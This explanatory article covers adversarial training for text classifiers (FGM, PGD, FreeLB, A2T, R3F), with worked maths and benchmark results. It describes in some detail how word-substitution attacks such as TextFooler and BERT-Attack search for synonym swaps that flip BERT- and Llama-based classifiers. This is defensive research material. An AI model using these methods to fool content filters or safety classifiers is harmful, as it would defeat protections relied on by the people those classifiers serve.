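# Adversarial training for text classifiers: FGM, A2T and robustness to word-substitution attacks

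## Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and how defences are scored

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by also training it on inputs altered to make it fail. It has two main forms for text classifiers. Embedding-perturbation training alters the numbers that represent words in the model, and its simplest method is FGM, the fast gradient method. Attack-based training alters the words themselves, and A2T (Attacking to Training) is a version that needs relatively little computation. Researchers have proposed both forms as defences against word-substitution attacks, in which an attacker swaps words for synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

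A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters and toxic-comment detectors are examples, but research on word-substitution attacks relies heavily on film reviews from IMDB, which the model must label as positive or negative. The model computes a probability for each label and picks the most probable label. It starts by looking up each word, or piece of a rare word, in a table of word embeddings, where a vector of numbers represents it in later calculations. In the common version of BERT, the pre-trained language model from Google that many of the experiments start from, each vector has 768 numbers.

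*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of published attacks, gives the example of a film review that reads "Perfect performance by the actor". A BERT-based classifier rates it positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier rate it negative with 100% confidence, though no reader would change their mind about the film.

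Attacks on longer texts need only a few more swaps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, made BERT misclassify more than 89% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. When they swapped words at random, however, its prediction usually stayed the same. Only a small share of the possible variants cause errors, so an attacker has to search for them.

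### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal, a source of replacements, a set of constraints and a search method. In the "spotless" example the goal is any label except the right one. (A targeted attack demands one particular wrong label, which makes a difference only when there are more than two.)

The obvious source of replacements is a thesaurus. Several attacks use WordNet, a large lexical database of English, but it lists few synonyms for many words and none for most proper nouns. Attackers can instead take the words whose embeddings lie closest to the original's. This gives as many candidates as they want, but some are very poor substitutes, because embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, noticed that word2vec embeddings put "better" next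 to "worst", and switched to GloVe embeddings to avoid the problem. However, GloVe also places opposites close together, with "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive".

That last example comes from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, who also supplied the repair that many later attacks rely on. Counter-fitting takes finished embeddings and moves them so as to reduce a sum of three costs. With the distance between two vectors defined as $d = 1 - \cos$, the costs are:

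- for each pair of known antonyms, $\max(0,\, 1 - d)$, which pushes the pair apart until the vectors stand at right angles;
- for each pair of known synonyms, $\max(0,\, d)$, which pulls the pair together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, $\max(0,\, d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$, which keeps the rest of the space from coming apart.

The 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs came from WordNet and a paraphrase database. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, but "afford" is a verb, which is one reason attacks also check the part of speech. An attacker uses counter-fitted vectors only to look up synonyms. They are separate from the classifier's own embeddings, which FGM shifts.

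Attackers can also use a language model to propose replacements. BERT was trained to predict masked words, so an attacker can mask a word and use BERT's predictions, which fit the grammar of the sentence but not necessarily its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that if "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad".

Most attacks therefore require a substitute to match the original word's part of speech. They also run the original and altered texts through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, and reject the variant if the angle between the two vectors is too large. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, also limits attacks to 50 candidate substitutes per word. An attack may change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in a much shorter news item. The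 benchmark also caps the query budget, the number of times an attack may consult the model about one text.

These filters let some bad substitutions through. One attack in Garg and Ramakrishnan's comparison turned a compliment to a restaurant into "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". When they asked people to judge the sentiment of texts from three datasets, accuracy was 90–96% on the originals and 79–83% on that attack's output. Some attacks counted as successful have therefore changed the text's meaning for human readers, and it is not an error for a classifier to change its answer on those texts.

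Most of the computing goes into the search. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate that a text of $N$ words with $M$ substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, because every word can stay as it is or take any of its substitutes. Ten words with five substitutes each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. The number can be large even when few swaps are allowed. A review of 215 words with 50 candidates per word has over 57 million variants with exactly two words changed. Yang and colleagues note that finding the variant with the fewest swaps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

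Attackers therefore use heuristics, most often a greedy search. The search ranks the words by how much the classifier depends on them, then works down the list, keeping the best replacement for each word before moving to the next. For the ten-word text this takes at most 60 queries, ten to rank the words and fifty to try the substitutes. However, a greedy search can miss a pair of swaps that fool the classifier only when made together.

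An attack's success depends heavily on how it searches for substitutions. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) attacked a convolutional network, an older and simpler kind of classifier than BERT, on IMDB. Substituting random WordNet synonyms reduced its accuracy from 87% to 45% and changed 22% of the words. Their greedy search, which draws on the same thesaurus, reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed under 4% of the words.

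### The attacks that defences face

Six attacks recur in experiments on defences. All can run as black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters.

**TextFooler**, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), ranks words by how far the prediction moves when each is deleted, then replaces them greedily in that order. The candidates for each word are up to 50 of its neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, filtered by part of speech and sentence similarity. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word.

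**PWWS**, an attack by Ren and colleagues, replaces words with WordNet synonyms and swaps names for others of the same type, such as one place name for another. It ranks words by multiplying how much the classifier relies on each word by how far the best substitute lowers the probability of the correct label, then replaces them greedily in that order.

BAE masks a word, uses BERT to predict replacements and filters the predictions. It works through the words greedily, in order of importance. It can also insert new words next to existing ones, a change that training on replacements alone does not cover. The variant that both replaces and inserts words is usually the strongest.

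**BERT-Attack** (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also takes candidates from BERT, but leaves the original word in place while BERT makes its predictions, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent. For words that BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces. The search is again greedy.

**PSO** (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*) accepts a replacement if it shares its sememes, the smallest units of meaning, with the original word in the HowNet dictionary. Its search, particle swarm optimisation, keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. In each of up to 20 rounds, it moves every version towards that version's own best result so far and the best result found by any of them, and also makes some random changes. This search tries combinations that a greedy search would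 skip, but it is slow. Morris and colleagues cut their IMDB test to 100 reviews because attacks of this kind needed over four days for 1,000.

**TextBugger** uses five kinds of edit. One replaces a word with one of its five nearest GloVe neighbours, and the other four misspell the word by inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters or substituting a lookalike character. A classifier's score against TextBugger therefore measures resistance to misspellings as well as to synonyms.

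Li and colleagues report that, on BERT classifiers fine-tuned on IMDB, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% with an average of 1,134 queries per review, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4% with 454. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) ran a greedy attack with WordNet synonyms on IMDB classifiers. It succeeded in 98% of cases against a classifier built on Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, and in 70% against one built on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

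### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability, and $S$ is the set of alterations open to the attacker. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches $S$ for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters until the loss is low even for that alteration. If the loss stays low for everything in $S$, nothing in $S$ can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover alterations outside $S$, and in practice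 nobody solves the inner maximisation exactly.

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Words are discrete and don't allow such small changes, so the formula needs adapting, and there are two places to do the maximisation.

One is the embeddings. Write $e(x)$ for the embeddings of the text, and the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y),$$

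where $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the greatest length allowed for the shift. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient of the loss gives a direction to move in. FGM takes one step of fixed length along it. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes several and returns to the allowed region after each. Either way the model trains on points that generally correspond to no word at all.

The other place is the text:

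$$\max_{x' \in \Omega(x)} L(\theta,\, x',\, y),$$

where $\Omega(x)$ contains every version of the text that the synonym sets permit, a synonym set being the list of replacements allowed for one word. Solving this means running a word-substitution attack inside the training loop, which Yoo and Qi put at up to tens of thousands of passes through the model for a single example, depending on the search. A2T brings the cost down with a cheaper attack that uses gradients only to decide which words to replace first. Its objective adds the loss on the altered text to the loss on the original, with equal weight, so that the model does not forget how to read ordinary reviews.

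Training on altered texts can teach the model wrong labels. Each altered text keeps the label $y$ of the original, so if a poor filter lets "good" become "bad", the model learns to classify a negative review as positive.

### Measures of robustness

Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. An attack is then applied only to those 920, since the other 80 are already misclassified. It finds a misclassified variant for 690 of the 920 and fails on the other 230.

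| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
| Accuracy under attack | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| Attack success rate | 690 / 920 | 75% |

Belde and colleagues calculate the attack success rate from the two accuracies, as $(92 - 23)/92$. This rate can mislead because its denominator is the number of reviews the classifier labels correctly before the attack, not the total number of reviews. A worse classifier that labels only 800 reviews correctly before the attack and 230 under attack has a success rate of 71%. That looks better than 75%, although no more reviews withstand the attack. Accuracy under attack is safer for comparing defences, with clean accuracy reported alongside it to show how much accuracy the defence loses on unaltered reviews.

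Benchmarks often also report the average number of queries an attack makes to the model, treating a higher count as a sign of robustness. For an undefended BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items, Li and colleagues measured 94.5% accuracy on clean text, 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, and an average of 317 queries per text. Query counts from different papers may not be comparable, since some, such as those from Belde and colleagues, are averaged only over successful attacks.

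Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness. When a review survives, a particular search under particular constraints has failed to find a substitution that fools the classifier, but a more thorough search might still find one. The score therefore depends on the attack's settings as well as the defence. It also depends on whether the attack searches afresh against the defended model. Reusing variants that fooled another model makes the test easier, because they were not chosen to exploit the defended model's weaknesses.

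### Three views of the two kinds of training

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) brought embedding perturbation to text as a form of regularisation, and reported better accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and less overfitting. On one view, FGM and its relatives only make classifiers somewhat better, and there is no particular reason to expect them to stop an attacker who swaps words.

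Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their benchmark that embedding perturbation does work as a defence, and that earlier versions looked weak because they kept the perturbation too small. With a larger search region, it beat the other defences they tested. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also treats it as a defence, and one that needs little compute. In its experiments, perturbations computed with one gradient step and with several steps pointed in similar directions, so the extra steps of PGD are largely redundant.

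Yoo and Qi argue that a defence should train on real word substitutions, the kind of input an attacker will send. Earlier work had mostly shown that such training protects against the attack used in it, a result they call "hardly surprising". Their case for A2T depends on whether it also protects against attacks not used in training.

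## FGM as a way to regularise a classifier

Miyato and colleagues offered their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier". Regularising a model means changing its training so that it memorises less and does better on texts it has not seen. Adversarial training had served as both a regulariser and a defence with images, but they gave two reasons for not using it as a defence with text. A shifted embedding matches no word, so nobody could type the input that the model trains on, and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer to make the shift directly.

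Neither reason proves that the method fails as a defence. Swapping a word also shifts its embedding, and a model trained to ignore small shifts might ignore this one too if the embeddings of synonyms are close enough together. Miyato and colleagues ran no word-substitution attack to test this, and reported error rates only for unaltered texts. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) later partly addressed the first reason by allowing only shifts towards existing words.

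### One training step

The classifier in the 2016 experiments was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The method needs only embeddings and gradients, however, so it carries over to other networks. Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The model reads $s$ and computes the loss $L(\theta, s, y)$ for the correct label $y$.
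2. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, works back from the loss to the embeddings and gives $g = \nabla_s L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Scaling $g$ to length $\epsilon$ gives the shift, $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
4. The model reads $s + r$ and computes a second loss, with the same label.
5. The optimiser changes $\theta$ to lower the sum $L(\theta, s, y) + L(\theta, s + r, y)$.

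The third step relies on the linear approximation $L(s + r) \approx L(s) + g \cdot r$, which holds for a short shift $r$. Among all shifts of length $\epsilon$, the one in the direction of $g$ makes the last term largest, at $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert$. FGM would therefore find the exact worst shift if the loss were linear, and it finds an approximation when the loss curves.

Take a text of one word, with the embedding $(0.5, 0.25)$, and a classifier that multiplies it by the weights $(3, 4)$. The result is the logit, the number that the model converts into a probability:

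$$3 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2.5$$

A logit of 2.5 gives the correct label, positive, a probability of 92.4% and a loss of 0.079. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.228, -0.303)$, with length 0.379. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the shift is $(-0.12, -0.16)$ and the embedding moves to $(0.38, 0.09)$. The logit falls to 1.5 and the loss rises to 0.201. The model trains on the sum of the two losses, 0.280. Adding $(0.16, -0.12)$ instead, a shift of the same length in another direction, leaves the logit at 2.5.

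The model could reduce the second loss without learning anything, simply by scaling up its embeddings. If it multiplied the embedding by ten and divided the weights by ten, the logit would still be 2.5, but a shift of length 0.2 would lower it only to 2.4. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings. They subtract from each coordinate its mean over the vocabulary and divide the result by its standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency. This fixes the scale of the embeddings, so $\epsilon$ has a fixed meaning. On IMDB they found that $\epsilon = 5$ worked well. An average review there has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so its normalised vector has a length of about $\sqrt{239 \times 256} \approx 247$, and the shift is about 2% of that.

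Miyato and colleagues also compute the shift $r$ with a frozen copy of the parameters and treat it as a constant during the update. The model thus learns to withstand the shift that is worst for it at that moment. Since $r$ depends on $g$, and $g$ on the parameters, a full derivative of the second loss would include the effect of the parameters on $r$, which would require second derivatives and more computing.

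The linear approximation also explains why the method regularises. Substituting the FGM shift gives

$$L(\theta, s + r, y) \approx L(\theta, s, y) + \epsilon \lVert \nabla_s L \rVert,$$

so training on the shifted text is roughly ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Of two solutions that fit the training texts equally well, the penalty favours the one whose loss is flatter around them. In the example, the approximation predicts a loss of 0.155 after the shift. The true figure of 0.201 is higher because the loss curves upwards.

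Virtual adversarial training does the same without labels. It replaces the loss on the correct label with the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the original and shifted texts, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. This trains the model to give the same output for both, whatever that output is, so it can also learn from unlabelled texts. Finding the shift takes an extra step because, with no shift, the outputs are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. The method therefore first adds a small random vector $d$, takes the gradient of the divergence there, and scales that gradient to length $\epsilon$.

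### Errors on unaltered text

Miyato and colleagues used 25,000 labelled IMDB reviews for training, along with 50,000 unlabelled ones, and tested on another 25,000. Their baseline already included two strong techniques, language-model pre-training and dropout (which sets random parts of the embeddings to zero during training), so any gain from adversarial training was in addition to the gains from these.

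| Training | IMDB test error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

Adversarial training reduced the baseline's errors on the 25,000 test reviews by 295, or about a sixth. Adding random noise to the same labelled reviews reduced them by fewer than 50.

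A random shift has much less effect on the loss than an FGM shift of the same length because it is usually almost at right angles to the gradient. An average review's vector has $239 \times 256 = 61{,}184$ dimensions, and in that many dimensions the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{61{,}184}$, or 1/247. To a first approximation, the random shift therefore changes the loss by 1/247 as much, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training amounts to training on noisy examples.

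Noise did better when it replaced the virtual adversarial shift and training included the unlabelled reviews. It then reduced the error by 0.61 points, compared with 1.48 for virtual adversarial training. About two-fifths of that method's gain therefore came from training the classifier to give consistent answers on more text, which doesn't require a well-chosen direction for the shift.

Adversarial training also lowered the error on the other datasets. The error fell from 6.24% to 5.61% on Amazon reviews of electronics, from 7.40% to 7.12% on Reuters news and from 0.90% to 0.79% on Wikipedia articles. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, it fell from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the few, very short labelled snippets, and that the model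 therefore favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

Training also rearranged the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". Random noise moved it only to sixth place, while adversarial training moved it to 19th and virtual adversarial training to 21st. Similarly, "good" fell from 4th to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Counter-fitting uses a list of antonyms to separate such pairs, but here the sentiment labels were enough, because a model cannot easily classify both words correctly after every small shift if a small shift leads from one to the other. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it, from cosine distances of 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331. Both changes are desirable for defending against synonym swaps, but a prediction depends on the whole network, not only on its first layer.

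### FGM on BERT-type models

BERT has far more parameters than the 2016 classifier and overfits easily on small datasets. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020) gives this as the reason for adding the shift to BERT's embeddings. 苏剑林 (2020), in *A Brief Discussion on Adversarial Training*, a blog post with code, also treats FGM as a regulariser and as a popular way to raise leaderboard scores. On the classification task IFLYTEK, a Chinese BERT model scored 62.46% with FGM and 60.29% without it. On TNEWS, also a classification task, the scores were 57.66% and 56.58%. This is weak evidence, because the scores without FGM come from a public leaderboard and not from matched runs. 苏剑林 also warns that luck in fine-tuning can change a score by several points. Replacing FGM with a gradient penalty gave 62.31% on IFLYTEK and 57.81%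 on TNEWS, about what the approximation above suggests.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence, though for a relative of FGM that takes several gradient steps and trains on the points along the way. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger and longer-trained version of BERT, and report the median of five runs. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement with 8,500 training sentences, the score rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another with 393,000 training pairs, it rose only from 90.2 to 90.6. A regulariser should help most where data are scarce, and these two results fit that. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training is known for lowering accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 15% on ImageNet.

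Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, that perturbing embeddings significantly improves accuracy on new texts. They attribute this to neurons becoming more specialised.

BERT's input for each word piece is the sum of three vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position and the text segment it belongs to. When adapting the method to BERT, Zhu and colleagues perturb only the first. They also don't normalise the embeddings, so in principle the model could weaken the perturbation's effect by making the embeddings larger. Fine-tuning is short and starts from pretrained embeddings, which probably leaves little opportunity for this. But without normalisation, $\epsilon$ has no fixed scale, so $\epsilon = 5$ for the normalised LSTM cannot be compared with $\epsilon = 1$ for BERT.

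Much of the code in circulation also differs from the 2016 method in what it shifts. The program that accompanied the paper, Google's *research/adversarial_text/graphs.py* (2017), shifts the output of the embedding layer, which holds a separate vector for every position in every text. If "good" occurs in three reviews, each occurrence gets its own shift. The Keras code by 苏剑林 shifts the embedding table instead, and so does a short PyTorch class that appears both in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a code tutorial, and in yang9112's discussion thread *Help for adversarial learning with pytorch lighting*. The class saves a copy of the table, adds the scaled gradient to it, runs the model on the batch again and then restores the copy. Shifting the table is easier to program because it doesn't require changing the model's structure.

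Because FGM shifts the embedding table, all occurrences of a word piece in a batch share one shift. This shift follows the sum of their gradients, which can conflict. Suppose a batch contains the one-word text from the example twice, once correctly labelled positive and once mislabelled negative. Separate shifts would lower the first logit to 1.5 and raise the second to 3.5, increasing both losses. The mislabelled copy has the larger gradient, so a shared shift raises both logits to 3.5. This reduces the loss on the correctly labelled copy from 0.079 to 0.030, so the shift is not adversarial for that copy.

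The second consequence is that all the texts in a batch share a single budget $\epsilon$, because the PyTorch class divides by the length of the gradient for the whole table. The 2016 formula gives each text its own $\epsilon$. If 32 texts had gradients of equal length and no word pieces in common, the PyTorch class would shift each by $\epsilon/\sqrt{32}$, or about $0.18\epsilon$. The same setting therefore perturbs each text less in a larger batch. A budget reported for "FGM" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the code implements.

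苏剑林 accepts that shifting the embedding matrix gives less varied examples, but argues that it still regularises. Yang, Cui and colleagues deliberately perturb the matrix in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, to gather the perturbations of each word across texts.

Implementations also differ in the loss. The tutorial's training loop adds the gradients of the original and shifted losses before a single update, as in the 2016 method. The Keras code updates the model on the shifted loss alone, so the model never trains directly on the original embeddings.

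Dropout causes a subtler mismatch. It disables a different random set of units on each pass, so the code computes the shift on a slightly different network from the one that receives it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same units disabled throughout a step. The tutorial's loop calls the model twice without doing this.

All these versions take about the same amount of compute. An ordinary training step has one forward pass and one backward pass, and FGM has two of each, so the time per step roughly doubles. In the tutorial's loop, the first backward pass supplies both the direction of the shift and the parameter gradients for the original text. PGD adds another forward and backward pass for every further step. FGM is also easy to adopt because bert4torch, a toolkit for BERT-type models, includes FGM, PGD and virtual adversarial training as ready-made functions.

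### The dispute over random noise

The 2016 control experiments seemed to settle that noise is a poor substitute for the gradient. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, reopened the question for pretrained models. Their method, R3F, draws a random vector $z$ from a normal or uniform distribution and minimises

$$L(\theta, s, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_S\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid s + z)\,\big],$$

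where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added up, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Apart from the random direction, this is close to virtual adversarial training. It needs two forward passes but only one backward pass. Counting a backward pass as two forward ones, as Aghajanyan and colleagues do, ordinary fine-tuning costs 3 units per step, R3F 4, and adversarial methods with one gradient step 6.

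The R3F paper fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and compared R3F with FreeLB and with SMART, which looks for the shift that changes the model's output most. On SST-2, a sentiment task, R3F reached 97.0%, SMART 96.9% and FreeLB 96.7%. On CoLA, R3F scored 71.2, SMART 70.6 and FreeLB 71.1. On a task with pairs of questions, FreeLB scored 92.6% and the other two 92.4%.

The comparison slightly favours R3F, because its figures are the best of ten runs, while the published FreeLB figures are medians of five. R3F's median on CoLA was 70.6, below FreeLB's 71.1. The results support the claim that noise does about as well as adversarial perturbations, which is still surprising if a random direction has almost no effect on the loss.

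Aghajanyan and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning a pretrained model on one narrow task can destroy general knowledge it acquired earlier, which they call representational collapse. To measure this, they fine-tuned a model on SST-2, froze it and trained only one new layer on top for each of six other tasks. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worst on all six, and the best model was always one trained with R3F or a variant of it, ahead of SMART. On this account, the benefit comes from keeping the model's outputs smooth, so that fine-tuning disturbs the pretrained representations less. Using an adversary to achieve this takes a lot of computation.

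The 2016 and 2020 results conflict less than they seem to. Miyato and colleagues' worst-performing noise experiment trained the model to predict the correct label despite the noise. Their other noise experiment, which achieved two-fifths of the gain, penalised the model for changing its answer when noise was added, as R3F does.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) replied with a direct comparison on BERT in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, keeping the training objective the same and changing only the kind of shift. They used MNLI, DREAM (questions about dialogues) and AlphaNLI (commonsense reasoning). The scores are accuracies in per cent, over three runs.

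| Fine-tuning | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| With random shifts | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| With adversarial shifts | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial shifts are better than random ones on all three tasks, but their results show this clearly only on MNLI. On AlphaNLI, the two score the same, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. On DREAM, adversarial shifts lead by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation reported between runs. The researchers also compute the loss on the correct label with the random shifts applied, so the experiment does not test R3F. It does suggest that using the gradient's direction helps in sentence classification, the kind of task closest to classifying film reviews.

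Adversarial training also had uneven results elsewhere, raising the score on SST-2 by 1.2 points but lowering it by 3.4 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Tuning may explain some of that loss, since FreeLB scored between 36.6% and 39.8% on the same task depending on its step size.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They divide it into an encoder, the pretrained part that turns words into context-dependent vectors, and the classifier on top. On SST-2 and MNLI, adversarial shifts changed the encoder's output much more than random ones did. On DREAM and HellaSwag, adversarial shifts raised the loss mainly by fooling the classifier, and changed the encoder's output little more than random ones did. When the researchers changed the attack to also push the encoder's output away from its original value, accuracy rose to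 66.4% on DREAM and 67.1% on AlphaNLI, at least two points higher than with either adversarial or random shifts in the table.

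## Larger embedding perturbations as a defence

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to raise accuracy on unaltered text, not as a defence. But they call an attacker who can shift embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who can only swap words. Swapping a word shifts its embedding, so a model that withstands all shifts up to a given length also withstands every swap within that length. Whether this covers the swaps attackers make depends on the maximum length, called the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues think earlier work set the budget too low to find out.

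### PGD and FreeLB

Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each of its steps, it can follow a loss that curves, which FGM's single step cannot. Let $\delta_t$ be the shift after $t$ steps and $g(\delta_t)$ the gradient of the loss at the shifted embeddings. Each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right),$$

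where $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which leaves a shift alone if its length is at most $\epsilon$ and otherwise scales it back to length $\epsilon$. After $K$ steps, the model trains on the final point, so an update takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes.

In the one-word classifier used earlier to illustrate FGM, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so five PGD steps of 0.03 have the same effect as one FGM step of 0.15. Both lower the logit from 2.5 to 1.75. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the projection would limit the shift to 0.1, and the logit would fall only to 2.0. In a real network, the gradient's direction changes between steps, so PGD can find a perturbation that raises the loss more than FGM's does.

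FreeLB moves the shift in the same way but also trains on the points it passes through. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings can supply the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD throws these parameter gradients away, and FreeLB uses them:

1. It draws a small random shift $\delta_0$ as a starting point.
2. At each of $K$ steps, it computes the loss at the current point, adds $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total, and moves the shift by the PGD formula.
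3. After the last step, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

The model therefore trains on the average loss at $K$ points, which start close to the original text and move away from it. An older method, FreeAT, updated the parameters at every step, so each new shift came from a slightly outdated model.

FreeLB saves one pass per update compared with PGD. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) timed one epoch (one run through the training texts) on IMDB. Ordinary fine-tuning took 1,059 seconds, while FreeLB took 4,457 and PGD 5,664, both with five steps.

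Zhu and colleagues checked whether this training makes a model robust to shifted embeddings. They ran PGD for 2,000 steps around correctly classified texts to find the largest rise in the loss. On CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, the median rise was 0.0006 for an ordinary model and 0.0001 for one trained with FreeLB. For a PGD-trained model it was 0.0128, about 20 times that of the ordinary model, although PGD training reduced the median rise on two other tasks. FreeLB seems more dependable than PGD training against embedding shifts, but the test involved no word swaps.

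### How the number of steps sets the budget

Li and colleagues removed the projection. The gradient in the PGD formula is divided by its own length, so every step adds a vector of length $\alpha$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\delta_{t+1}\rVert \le \lVert\delta_t\rVert + \alpha, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \lVert\delta_0\rVert + t\alpha.$$

Without projection, $t$ steps can move the embeddings at most $t\alpha$ from their starting point, so the number of steps limits the perturbation in place of $\epsilon$. The embeddings move that far only if all the steps point the same way. Thirty steps of 0.03 could move them 0.9 in a straight line, but only 0.16 if each step were at right angles to all the others.

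The same thing happens when there is a projection but $\epsilon$ is too large for it to take effect. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) lists the default settings of TextDefender, the code library that Li and colleagues released: a random start of length at most 0.05, five steps of 0.03, and a limit of $\epsilon = 1$. The shift can't exceed $0.05 + 5 \times 0.03 = 0.20$, so the limit never applies and the real budget is 0.2 instead of the stated 1.

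Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with different values of $\epsilon$ and attacked each model. BERT without a defence kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
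| No projection | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

The last two rows are identical, as they should be if no shift ever reached a length of 1. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout, so robustness improved with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

This is the best evidence that the size of the perturbation itself matters, because the comparison changes $\epsilon$ but not the training method. Under BERT-Attack, however, FreeLB did no better with a large $\epsilon$ than with a tiny one. Most of the differences in the BERT-Attack column are within the sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for 1,000 attacked texts.

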